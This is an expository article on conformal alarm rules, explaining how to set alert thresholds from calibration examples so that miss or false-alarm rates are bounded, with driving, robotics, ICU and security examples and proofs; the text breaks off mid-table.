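# Conformal alarm rules for unsafe situations: setting alert thresholds from calibration examples and safety scores

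## What a conformal alarm rule is

A conformal alarm rule is a method for deciding when a warning system should sound. The system gives each situation a score for how safe it looks and alerts when the score is low. "Conformal" means that the designer decides what counts as low by ranking new scores against those of past situations with known outcomes. Under one assumption about how the past situations relate to the new one, this bounds how often a dangerous situation will pass without an alert. The bound holds even when there are few examples and the predictor that produces the scores is poor.

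*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a car that warns its driver. Sensors record the positions of the surrounding cars, and a simulator uses them to forecast where those cars will go over a short horizon. From the forecast, the system computes a single number, for instance the smallest distance between the driver's car and any other. It then has to decide whether to warn the driver without knowing what the other cars will do. The forecast may show a car moving up and to the left when it will actually move up and to the right.

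A conformal alarm rule involves two scores. The *true safety score* measures what happens, here the distance the cars actually keep, and is known only afterwards. A situation is *unsafe* if its true safety score, with no alert given, falls below a limit the designer set in advance, say two metres. The *surrogate score* is the number available in time to act on, here the distance in the forecast. The two scores need not share a unit. In a second application, a robot arm that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues use a neural network's predicted probability of a successful grasp as the surrogate score, while the true outcome is whether the arm picked up and carried the object. By convention, higher scores mean safer situations.

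The *threshold* is a number on the surrogate scale, and the alert sounds when the surrogate score is at or below it. It doesn't have to equal the safety limit, though the designer could set it there if the simulator were perfect. A simulator that tends to overestimate gaps might need a threshold of five metres to catch the situations that end with a gap below two metres.

Because the definition says "with no alert given", a driver who brakes at the alert and stays ten metres clear was still in an unsafe situation if the gap would otherwise have closed to one metre. Once a warning system is running, drivers react to its alerts, and the recordings no longer show what would have happened without them. The most reliable labels therefore probably come from driving recorded without alerts.

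A *calibration set* is a collection of past examples, each with its surrogate score and true outcome, that the designer uses to compute the threshold. The simulator must not have been trained on these examples. Luo and colleagues used an existing trajectory predictor, Trajectron++, which had been trained on the training portion of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They therefore calibrated on the validation portion, which left them with 50 to 70 unsafe examples.

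### Two error rates

Suppose a log of 1,000 driving situations contains 40 unsafe ones, a *base rate* of 4%. A rule that alerts in 38 of those 40 has a *miss rate* of 2 in 40, or 5%. If it also alerts in 96 of the 960 safe situations, its *false-alarm rate* is 10%. In symbols,

$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr(\text{no alert} \mid \text{unsafe}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr(\text{alert} \mid \text{safe}).$$

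The two rates have different denominators, and either can easily be brought to zero on its own. A system that always alerts has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and one that never alerts has the reverse. A device that ignores the road and sounds at random 95% of the time has a miss rate of only 5%, but its false-alarm rate is 95%. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from the miss rate alone. Luo and colleagues give the false-alarm rate lower priority because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience, while a missing one can be a catastrophe, but their stated goal still covers both rates.

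The best attainable pair of rates depends on the surrogate score. If safe and unsafe situations have the same distribution of scores, no threshold beats the random device. If the two distributions do not overlap, a single threshold brings both rates to zero. Real scores fall between these extremes, and more calibration data cannot remove the overlap.

### Exchangeability

When five cards are dealt from a shuffled deck, every order of those five cards is equally likely, so the ace of spades is as likely to come fifth as first. Random sequences with this property are *exchangeable*. They need not be independent: once the ace of spades has been dealt, it cannot appear again. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) formally defines $(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ as exchangeable if it has the same joint distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$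 for every permutation $\sigma$. In other words, if the values are known but their order is not, the order is a random shuffle.

Exchangeability includes drawing cards without replacement and drawing independently from a single distribution, which is the most common assumption in machine learning, but it is broader than both. The textbook's example is a pair of bits that is (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two bits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable, even though a first bit of 0 raises the probability that the second is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

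For an alarm rule, the sequence consists of the calibration examples followed by the new situation. The assumption means that a person given all the cases, shuffled and without dates, could do no better than chance at picking out the new one. Calibrating the rule in summer and deploying it in snow would violate this assumption.

Luo and colleagues call exchangeability a strong assumption, though weaker than independence. Trajectories from the same driving scene resemble each other, so to satisfy the assumption they drew one trajectory at random from each scene. On the road, a driver meets many situations in the same journey. Each can individually be exchangeable with the calibration set even though the situations depend on one another. The bound then applies to every situation, but the misses may cluster. Clustering hardly matters to an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one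 collision, but a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry because several of its cars could fail at once.

### The equal-rank fact

Everything else rests on one consequence of exchangeability: a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.

Take nine past unsafe situations whose surrogate scores, in metres of forecast clearance, were 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4 and 4.8. A tenth unsafe situation arrives. Ten different scores can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all equally likely. In 9! = 362,880 of those orders the largest score comes last. The chance that the new score is the highest of the ten is therefore 1 in 10, and the same count gives 1 in 10 for any other rank. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, state the general form. With $N$ old scores, no ties, and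 $s_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest old score,

$$\Pr\left(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}\right) = \frac{k}{N+1}.$$

An alarm rule can set its threshold at 4.8 metres, the highest of the nine scores. It then misses the tenth unsafe situation only if that situation's score is above all nine, which has a 1 in 10 chance. With the threshold at 3.4 metres, the second-highest score, the rule misses if the new score is one of the top two among the ten, which has a 2 in 10 chance. If scores can tie, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 10 for the first threshold and 2 in 10 for the second.

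The argument does not depend on distances, the shape of the distribution or the quality of the simulator, so Angelopoulos and colleagues can state the guarantee for any model and any sample size. A bad simulator still causes more false alarms. It gives some unsafe situations high scores, which raise the threshold, and more safe situations then fall below it.

The 1 in 10 probability covers the whole procedure of collecting nine unsafe examples, setting the threshold at their highest score, and then meeting a tenth. Once the threshold is set at 4.8 metres, it has a fixed miss rate that nobody knows. If the scores are independent draws, the chance that all nine fell in the lowest 80% of the distribution is $0.8^9$, about 13%, and the rule then misses more than one unsafe situation in five. Other calibration sets give thresholds that miss far fewer, and the miss rate averages 10% across calibration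 sets. Statisticians call a bound on this average a *marginal guarantee*.

One more step needs justifying, because the nine scores came only from unsafe situations. If a sequence of cases is exchangeable, the unsafe cases in it are exchangeable among themselves, just as red cards taken in order from a shuffled deck are still shuffled. A new unsafe case is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the old unsafe ones, and the safe cases don't affect this.

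Ranking against all past cases together would control only the overall error rate, which can hide a large difference between classes. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured this difference on a standard collection of 4,601 messages, some of them spam. His procedure returns the set of labels that the ranking does not rule out, and it errs when the set omits the true label. He aimed for a 5% error rate, using 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over eight random runs, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam. When he ranked each message only against its own class, the two class rates became 5.10% and 5.15%. In a warning system, where unsafe cases are usually a small minority, a low overall error rate could hide a much higher miss rate.

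### How this differs from tuning on a validation curve

The more familiar way to set a threshold is to train a classifier, run it on validation data and plot its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which traces one error rate against the other as the threshold moves. The designer then picks a point where the miss rate looks low enough. Luo and colleagues object that this method has no performance guarantee. For example, a threshold of 4.8 metres misses none of the nine unsafe cases, so the miss rate on the curve is 0%, but by the rank argument the average is 10%. The curve underestimates the miss rate because the designer chose the threshold using the same scores used to evaluate it.

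| Unsafe examples | Misses among them at the chosen threshold | Miss rate read off the curve | Average miss rate on a new unsafe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 20% |
| 99 | 4 | 4.0% | 5% |
| 999 | 49 | 4.9% | 5% |

The last column is the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of examples plus one. This correction barely changes the miss rate when there are a thousand unsafe examples, but with nine examples and no misses it raises the rate from zero to one in ten. People who build warning systems tend to have few unsafe examples, so the correction usually matters to them.

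Vovk discusses the same contrast for spam filters, where the designer wants to cap the share of genuine email that lands in the spam folder. He says the usual recipe, choosing the point on the curve with the desired error, has no precise meaning because the designer has only an estimate of the true curve. Counting ranks out of $n+1$ instead of $n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples in a given class, gives the recipe a precise meaning and a proof. He also shows that, for each class, the conformal rank and the error rate read off the curve differ by at most $1/(n+1)$. In practice, a conformal threshold is the usual validation threshold with a small correction in the cautious direction.

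Attaching a confidence bound to a validation estimate takes more data. Suppose a fixed warning system catches 30 dangerous situations out of 30. A system with a true miss rate of 5% would do that about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30}$), so the perfect record does not establish with high confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Luo and colleagues can offer a 5% guarantee from about 30 unsafe examples because their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it bounds the average miss rate over calibration sets. The miss rate of the particular threshold in the car could be higher than 5%.

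### Origins

The underlying method, conformal prediction, goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (1998), in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik sought a measure of confidence for a single new prediction. They used the support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples called support vectors. Their procedure added the new example to the training set under each possible label and counted the support vectors. Since every order of the examples is equally likely, the new example is no more likely than any other to be a support vector, so a label that makes it one of very few is suspect. In a test on 100 handwritten twos and sevens, choosing labels by this measure gave five errors, while the ordinary machine made one, so they kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the new measure to judge how far to trust them. The category-by-category version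 followed in 2003. Vovk's web page *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)* lists it as "Mondrian Confidence Machine", by Vovk, Lindsay, Nouretdinov and Gammerman. The name is a tribute to Piet Mondrian, according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020). Luo and colleagues applied this version to warning systems in a paper that first circulated in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2023. In their review of the robotics literature, Feldman and colleagues discuss that work alongside earlier conformal anomaly detectors. Those detectors used the same ranking idea to limit false alarms, whereas Luo and colleagues ranked against unsafe examples to limit misses.

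## Choosing which error to bound

The ranking argument works for any group of past cases, so a designer has to choose which group to rank against. Ranking against unsafe examples limits misses, and ranking against safe examples limits false alarms. A designer can also limit the share of all situations that turn out unsafe without an alert, or limit misses and false alarms together, and each of these four options needs different data.

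| Target | Quantity limited | Labelled examples needed | What stays unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | $\Pr(\text{no alert} \mid \text{unsafe})$ | Unsafe cases | False alarms |
| False-alarm rate | $\Pr(\text{alert} \mid \text{safe})$ | Safe cases | Misses |
| Joint rate | $\Pr(\text{unsafe and no alert})$ | All cases, in their natural proportions | False alarms, and the miss rate when unsafe cases are rare |
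| Miss and false-alarm rates together | Both conditional rates | Safe and unsafe cases | Neither, but there may be no threshold that qualifies |

### Misses alone or false alarms alone

To limit false alarms, the designer ranks a new situation's score against the scores of safe examples. With 99 safe drives and the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores, a new safe drive has a 5 in 100 chance of scoring at or below the threshold and setting off a false alarm. This calculation uses no unsafe drives, so the limit holds even if the forecast gives unsafe situations the same scores as safe ones, in which case the rule misses 95% of the unsafe situations. Similarly, a limit on misses doesn't limit false alarms. The device that sounds at random 95% of the time misses only 5% of unsafe situations, but it also sounds in 95% of safe ones.

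A limit on false alarms doesn't determine how many failures a method will catch. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested two existing methods for monitoring robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both methods calibrate on successful runs only, and each had a 20% limit on false alarms. On familiar tasks their false-alarm rates were similar, 19.2% and 18.0% on average, but one caught 72.9% of failures by the time the failures began and the other caught 54.4%.

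Both of these limits are conditional, so they still hold when the base rate changes. If unsafe situations become twice as common next winter but look the same as before, a 5% miss limit still holds. A limit on the joint rate may fail after such a change.

### The joint rate and forecasts of the safety margin

The joint rate usually comes in when a system forecasts how large the safety margin will be. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, built such monitors for simulated systems, among them an anaesthesia controller, a heated tank and a group of moving agents that must not collide. From the current state, each monitor predicts a range for the margin, which is positive if the run meets its safety requirement and negative if it breaks it. The method is *conformalised quantile regression*. An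 alarm needs only the lower end of the range, which simplifies the steps:

1. Train a model to predict the 5% quantile of the margin, the value that the margin falls below 5% of the time. The training loss charges 0.95 for every unit by which the prediction $\hat q(x)$ is too high and 0.05 for every unit by which it is too low, which pushes the prediction down to the point where about 5% of outcomes lie below it.
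2. On a calibration set containing all kinds of cases, compute how far each prediction overshot the true margin $y_i$, that is, $E_i = \hat q(x_i) - y_i$.
3. Sort the overshoots and take the one at position $\lceil 0.95(n+1) \rceil$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. With 99 cases this is the 95th smallest. Call it $\tau$.
4. For a new case, compute the corrected lower limit $L(x) = \hat q(x) - \tau$ and alert if it is at or below the safety limit.

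Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7 metres in the driving example. If the model predicts a lower limit of 2.4 metres, the corrected limit is 1.7 metres. That is below the two-metre safety limit, so the alert sounds. If the model's lower limits were too cautious on the calibration set, $\tau$ is negative and the correction raises the predicted limit.

By the rank argument, the true margin falls below the corrected limit in at most 5% of cases. Every missed unsafe case is one of these, because the corrected limit was above two metres and the actual gap ended below two metres. Therefore

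$$\Pr(\text{unsafe and no alert}) \le 5\%.$$

A 5% limit on the joint rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe and get no alert, does not limit the miss rate among unsafe cases to 5%. If only 2% of cases are unsafe, a system that never alerts misses all of them but has a joint rate of 2%, which is within the limit. Cairoli and colleagues give a similar example, in which the ranges contain the true margin in every safe case and in no unsafe case. These ranges still meet their overall target if the share of unsafe cases equals the permitted error.

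The two kinds of limit are related by

$$\text{joint rate} = \text{miss rate} \times \text{base rate}.$$

If 2% of situations are unsafe, a 5% miss limit keeps the joint rate, the share of all situations that are both unsafe and missed, to at most 0.1%. A 5% joint limit doesn't constrain the miss rate, because 5% divided by 2% is 250%. To get a 5% miss limit from a joint limit, a designer would have to know the base rate and set the joint limit at 0.1%. Ranking can support that limit only with at least 999 calibration cases, of which about 20 would be unsafe. Ranking against unsafe cases directly takes 19 of them, so using the joint limit doesn't reduce the number of unsafe cases needed.

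Cairoli and colleagues split the calibration set by the sign of the margin and compute a separate correction for each part, instead of a single correction for the whole set. This limits the miss rate of an alarm that sounds whenever the resulting range includes a negative margin. The drawback is that more ranges can be inconclusive, meaning that they include both positive and negative margins. The size of this drawback varied a lot between their test systems, where the permitted error was 10%. For the anaesthesia controller, the single correction wrongly labelled 3.5% of states safe. The separate corrections removed those errors and left 6.5% of states with an inconclusive range. For three moving agents, the same kind of error fell from 4% to 0.5%, but inconclusive ranges rose from 27% to 60%.

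In some tests the ranges became useless, for instance when the researchers measured the agents' margin in time instead of distance. Violations were so scarce that the separate corrections made the range inconclusive in every state, and an alarm built on it would sound constantly. The range's average width rose from 0.12 to 2.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. The single correction had looked excellent on the same system, probably because there were so few violations on which it could err.

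The joint rate is still the right quantity for someone responsible for total harm, such as an operator who must keep unannounced failures below one in 10,000 runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) derives limits of this kind in two ways for software agents whose steps a monitor can block. In the first, if an episode has $H$ steps and the monitor lets through at most a share $\delta/H$ of violating steps, the chance that an episode contains an unblocked violation is at most $\delta$. With 20 steps and a 5% limit per episode, the monitor may miss only 0.25% of violating steps. The second uses conformal risk control, a method that keeps an average loss below a limit. It calibrates on whole episodes and counts those in which any violation gets through. This avoids dividing by $H$, but the limit is joint, so a monitor that blocks nothing can satisfy it when few episodes contain violations.

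### How many alerts are real

Someone who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real, which depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates.

If 1% of 10,000 cases are unsafe, a rule with a 5% miss rate and an 11% false-alarm rate alerts in 95 of the 100 unsafe cases and 1,089 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 8% of its 1,184 alerts are therefore real. Catching the other five unsafe cases would raise this only to 8.4%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to just under 1%.

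In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{miss rate})}{\pi\,(1-\text{miss rate}) + (1-\pi)\,(\text{false-alarm rate})}.$$

Podolinsky and colleagues put their two guaranteed limits into this formula to get a lower bound on the share of alerts that are real. With at least 35% of failures caught in time and at most 20% false alarms, the bound was about 71%. It was this high despite the loose limits because the robots failed in about 58% of the runs. With a 1% failure rate, the same limits would give a bound of only 1.7%.

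### Limiting both rates at once

A designer who wants to limit both rates can't choose a threshold using only one group, because that threshold may break the limit for the other. *Learn-then-Test*, the method that Podolinsky and colleagues used, starts with a list of candidate thresholds and assumes that each breaks at least one limit until the calibration data make that implausible.

Suppose the limits are 10% for misses and 20% for false alarms. For each candidate threshold, the designer counts the misses among the unsafe calibration examples and computes the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true miss rate were 10%. With 29 unsafe examples and no misses, the probability is $0.9^{29}$, about 4.7%. The designer does the same for false alarms among the safe examples, using the 20% limit. The threshold passes if the larger of the two probabilities is below the permitted error,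 say 5%. Using the larger probability requires no further correction, because a bad threshold breaks at least one limit, and the test for that limit alone would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time.

Testing many candidate thresholds requires a correction, because one of them may pass by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues tested 181 thresholds in sequences from 40 starting points and allowed each sequence an error of 0.25%, for a total of 10%. At the 0.25% level, even a threshold with no misses needs 57 unsafe examples to establish a 10% miss limit, whereas ranking needs nine. The extra examples provide a *high-probability guarantee*, meaning that for at least 90% of calibration sets, both limits hold for the deployed threshold. The ranking limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

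*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a simpler version for a language model that can decline to answer. The procedure chooses the thresholds on one part of the data, freezes them, and then uses another part to compute an upper limit for each of two error rates. It splits the permitted 10% failure probability equally between the two limits. In one test, no errors in 41 cases gave an upper limit of 7% for the first rate, and no errors in 22 cases gave 13% for the second.

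If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold. This happened often in the robot experiments, which had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. With a 10% limit on false alarms, Podolinsky and colleagues found no useful detection target that passed in at least half of their 14 runs. With a 20% limit, the highest target that did was catching 35% of failures in time, which passed in seven runs. On new episodes of familiar tasks, the thresholds from those seven runs caught 58% of failures with 10% false alarms, but the guarantee would have allowed a monitor to miss up to 65% of failures.

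Podolinsky and colleagues contrast this with one of the methods calibrated on successes, which always returned a threshold but met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs. The comparison is a little harsh because that method has a marginal guarantee, which applies to the average false-alarm rate across runs. That average was at or very near the limit at every setting, so some individual runs were bound to exceed it. Their better argument is that a refusal gives the designer a warning before deployment.

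*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) separates two causes of refusal for a system that silences false alarms in intensive care. If the observed risk exceeds the limit, the model is the problem. If the observed risk is within the limit but its upper confidence bound is not, there are too few examples. More data would help only in the second case. Any rule that can refuse needs a default like this system's, which silences nothing when no policy passes, so clinicians hear every alarm as before.

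### Two thresholds and a human in between

Some designers keep both limits by letting the system leave some cases undecided. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this to computer-security alerts. The system escalates the most suspicious alerts, closes the least suspicious ones, and leaves the rest to an analyst. One limit caps the share of harmless alerts that it escalates, and the other caps the share of real threats that it closes. Each limit has its own threshold, so the designer can keep both even when the score separates threats from harmless alerts poorly, but more alerts then go to the analyst.

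With both budgets at 1%, the system decided 73.7% of cases in a simulated security centre. It escalated 0.99% of harmless alerts and closed 1.01% of threats. About half of the alerts left to the analyst were real threats, so the analyst got the cases in which the score was least informative. When classifiers trained on one set of network traffic were applied to another, recalibration still met the budgets, but the worst-affected classifiers deferred 79% to 99% of alerts. The threat budget covers only the threats that the system closes by itself, so an analyst with too many deferred alerts may still miss threats among them. In a car, there is no time to defer the decision to anyone.

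### When failures are too rare to collect

Setting a limit on misses requires unsafe examples, which Luo and colleagues point out can be very expensive to collect. If one case in 10,000 is unsafe, collecting the 19 unsafe examples needed for a 5% miss limit takes about 190,000 logged cases.

Simulation can supply the unsafe examples that real-world data rarely contain. Partly for this reason, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, used a simulated racing car and a simulated balancing pole. Their system predicts the chance that the car will still be on the track some time later, and a conformal step limits the gap between the average prediction and the true share of safe outcomes within a group of similar predictions. They did not choose an alarm threshold, so whoever receives the prediction has to decide when to act. They also rebalanced their training and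 test data to equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so the predicted chances need recalibrating before anyone uses them to estimate risk on a real road.

Simulation doesn't help when nobody knows what the next failure will look like. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about language models, where new attacks and kinds of harm keep appearing that aren't in any labelled collection. A miss limit calibrated on past attacks applies only to similar attacks. The paper therefore builds its detectors from safe inputs alone, and they flag any input that looks unusual.

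For such a detector, a false-alarm limit is the only one of the four that the data can usefully support. Safe examples are plentiful, so the limit can be tight, and a team can set it by how many false alarms it can review. A team that can review ten a day among 10,000 safe cases would set it at 0.1%. The number of unsafe cases that get through then depends entirely on the score. On Llama 3 8B, a detector from Chen and colleagues ranked a random unsafe input as more unusual than a random safe one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.2% for a classifier trained with unsafe examples. On the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, the better of their two detectors reached 79.4%, compared with 98.2% for the classifier.

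The researchers measured these figures on unsafe inputs they already had, so the figures don't bound future misses. A few examples of known failures are still worth keeping. When Chen and colleagues adjusted their detectors using a small labelled set, about 1% of the data, performance came close to the best they considered attainable.

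## Setting the threshold from known-unsafe examples

A designer who has chosen to limit misses needs only the unsafe calibration examples to set the threshold. The version of the rule that Luo and colleagues published ranks each new situation as it arrives, while the more common version uses the same ranking to set one fixed threshold. The two usually give the same alerts and never differ by more than one rank. With 19 unsafe examples and a 5% target, though, that one-rank difference makes one version alert in every situation while the other still works.

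### The published algorithm

The algorithm takes the calibration examples, the safety limit, a setting $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and the surrogate score $s$ of a new situation.

1. Keep only the calibration examples whose true safety score fell below the safety limit. Let $M$ be their number, and list their surrogate scores.
2. Let $N$ be the number of scores on the list that are lower than $s$.
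3. Let $t$ be the number of scores on the list that equal $s$. Draw a whole number $U$ from 0 to $t$, with each value equally likely. If there are no ties, $U$ is 0.
4. Compute the rank fraction

$$q = \frac{N + U + 1}{M + 1}.$$

5. Alert if $q \le 1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise stay silent.

The numerator is the position the new score would take in the sorted list, counting from the most dangerous. A high $q$ means that the new situation looks safer than nearly all the situations that turned out unsafe. The system raises an alarm unless $q$ is high.

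The random number $U$ matters only when scores tie. Ties are rare if the score is a distance measured to the millimetre, but common if a model grades situations from 1 to 5. If the new situation and four unsafe examples all score 3, the new situation could take any of five places among them, and $U$ determines which.

### Why the bound holds

The claim is that if the new situation is unsafe, the algorithm misses it with probability at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$.

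Suppose the new situation is unsafe. The unsafe cases are exchangeable with one another, so if we pool its score with the $M$ calibration scores and ignore their order, each of the $M+1$ scores is equally likely to be the new one.

Once the cards are sorted, the new card is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to $M+1$, with or without ties. For example, if five cards share a value and fill positions 12 to 16, the new card is one of them with probability $5/(M+1)$. The draw of $U$ then puts it in each of the five positions with probability 1/5, so each position still has probability $1/(M+1)$.

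The algorithm stays silent if the position is greater than $(1-\varepsilon)(M+1)$. The number of such positions is

$$(M+1) - \lfloor (1-\varepsilon)(M+1) \rfloor = \lceil \varepsilon (M+1) \rceil,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number and $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up. Rounding up adds less than one, so there are fewer than $\varepsilon(M+1)+1$ silent positions. Dividing by the total number of positions gives

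$$\Pr(\text{no alert} \mid \text{unsafe}) = \frac{\lceil \varepsilon (M+1) \rceil}{M+1} < \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

This holds for any set of numbers on the cards, so it also holds on average over all possible sets.

A designer who wants at most 5% misses therefore shouldn't enter 5% as the setting. With 29 unsafe examples, that would leave two silent positions out of 30, a miss rate of 6.7%. Luo and colleagues call the extra term $1/(M+1)$ the discretization error and subtract it in advance. For a target miss rate $\varepsilon^*$, they set

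$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon^* - \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

With 29 examples and a 5% target, $\varepsilon$ is set to 1.7%. The alarm then stays silent for one of the 30 positions, so the miss rate is 3.3%. The journal version of the paper is slightly inconsistent, because it requires $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$ to be strictly less than the target but then picks the $\varepsilon$ that makes the two equal. The 2022 conference version by Luo and colleagues requires "at most". The choice is sound either way, because the miss rate is strictly below the bound.

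If $M$ is $1/\varepsilon^* - 1$ or less, the setting is zero or negative. Since $q$ is never greater than 1, the system then alerts in every situation. For a 5% target, the published algorithm needs at least 20 unsafe examples to avoid this.

### The order-statistic rule

The $k$-th smallest number in a list is called its $k$-th *order statistic*. Feldman and colleagues give the standard conformal choice of $k$, which for an alarm with target $\varepsilon^*$ is

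$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\varepsilon^*) \rceil, \qquad \text{alert if } s \le s_{(k)},$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest unsafe score. The designer computes this threshold once, so the deployed system needs one stored number instead of the whole list, and no random draw.

The proof uses the same cards. At least $k$ of the $M+1$ cards have scores at or below the $k$-th smallest score in the combined set, and each card is equally likely to be the new one. The new score is therefore at or below that value with probability at least $k/(M+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon^*$.

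The rule compares the new score with the $k$-th smallest calibration score, while the argument so far uses the $k$-th smallest score in the combined set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that both comparisons always give the same answer, a result they call the replacement lemma. Adding a score to a list can't raise its $k$-th smallest value, so a new score at or below the combined set's $k$-th smallest value is also at or below the calibration set's. If the new score is above the combined set's $k$-th smallest value, it comes after the first $k$ scores in sorted order. Removing it leaves that value unchanged, so the new score is also above the calibration set's $k$-th smallest value. The miss rate is therefore at most $\varepsilon^*$, even when scores tie.

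It is often easier to count from the top of the list. The threshold is the $j$-th highest unsafe score, where

$$j = \lfloor (M+1)\,\varepsilon^* \rfloor,$$

and if scores never tie, the miss rate is exactly $j/(M+1)$. If $j$ is zero, no score on the list is high enough and the system must always alert. A usable threshold therefore takes at least $1/\varepsilon^* - 1$ unsafe examples: 9 for a 10% target, 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

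A team that already has software for picking a threshold from validation data can keep using it with a stricter error limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the usual method chooses the conformal threshold if the permitted error on the calibration set is $\varepsilon^* - (1-\varepsilon^*)/M$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is the target miss rate and $M$ is the number of unsafe examples. With 39 unsafe examples and a 5% target, the limit is 2.6%, or one miss in 39.

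*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) lists the work of Luo and colleagues alongside the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues. Both take the threshold from the sorted scores of one class, but the umbrella algorithm picks a different position in the sorted list to get a stronger guarantee, one that is high-probability instead of marginal.

### A worked example

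Suppose a driver-warning team has recorded 39 situations in which the gap between two cars closed to less than two metres. These are the forecast clearances for those situations, invented for this example, in metres and in sorted order.

| Position | Surrogate scores of the unsafe examples |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7 |
| 11–20 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0 |
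| 21–30 | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8, 3.9, 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 |
| 31–39 | 4.5, 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.3, 5.6, 6.1, 6.8, 8.3 |

For a target miss rate of 5%, $k = \lceil 40 \times 0.95 \rceil = 38$, so the threshold is the 38th smallest score, 6.8 metres.

In one new situation, the forecast clearance is 4.6 metres, which is below the 6.8-metre threshold, so the alert sounds. In another, the forecast clearance is 11 metres, so the alert does not sound.

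The *conformal p-value* carries more information than the alert alone. For an alarm rule, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{unsafe scores} \ge s\}}{M+1},$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Eight of the unsafe scores are at or above 4.6, so the p-value of the first situation is 9/40, or 0.225. None is at or above 11, so the p-value of the second is 1/40, or 0.025.

Comparing the p-value with the target gives the same alerts as the threshold. The system is silent when at least $k$ unsafe scores are below $s$, so at most $M-k$ are at or above it. The p-value is then at most $(M-k+1)/(M+1)$, which is the largest multiple of $1/(M+1)$ that doesn't exceed $\varepsilon^*$. So the order-statistic rule alerts exactly when $p > \varepsilon^*$. The p-value is useful because users with different targets can all read the same number. At 4.6 metres, for example, a user who accepts 20% misses would get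 an alert, but one who accepts 25% wouldn't.

Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret the p-value as the result of a statistical test of the hypothesis that the new situation belongs with the unsafe ones. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, so a rule calibrated on unsafe examples sounds the alarm when the p-value is large. This can confuse people who are used to anomaly detectors calibrated on safe examples, which sound the alarm when the p-value is small.

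*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that would show this p-value to test pilots, who would abort the manoeuvre when it passed the chosen miss rate. The paper calls it a measure of the risk facing the pilot, which is fair in the sense that higher values are worse, but the p-value is not the probability of danger. If 100 of 100,000 drives were unsafe, on average two or three of those 100 would score below everything on a list of 39 and get a p-value of 1, the highest possible. If only 0.1% of the safe drives scored that low, they would add about 100 more, and a p-value of 1 would mean about a 2% chance of danger.

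The p-value also can't fall below $1/(M+1)$, however safe the manoeuvre looks. With the 50 unsafe simulated flights that Feldman and colleagues used, this minimum is about 2%.

### Where the two rules disagree

In the example, the published algorithm uses the setting $0.05 - 1/40 = 0.025$ and alerts when $q \le 0.975$. The situation at 4.6 metres has 31 unsafe scores below it, so $q = 32/40 = 0.8$ and the alert sounds. The situation at 11 metres has $q = 1$, so it gets no alert. The order-statistic rule gives the same result in both cases.

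The two rules give different results for a forecast clearance of 7.5 metres. This is above the order-statistic rule's threshold of 6.8 metres, so that rule does not alert. But 38 unsafe scores are below 7.5 metres, which makes $q$ exactly 0.975, and the published algorithm alerts. Its threshold is in effect the highest score on the list, 8.3 metres.

| Unsafe examples | Published algorithm: threshold | Miss rate | Order-statistic rule: threshold | Miss rate |
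|---|---|---|---|---|
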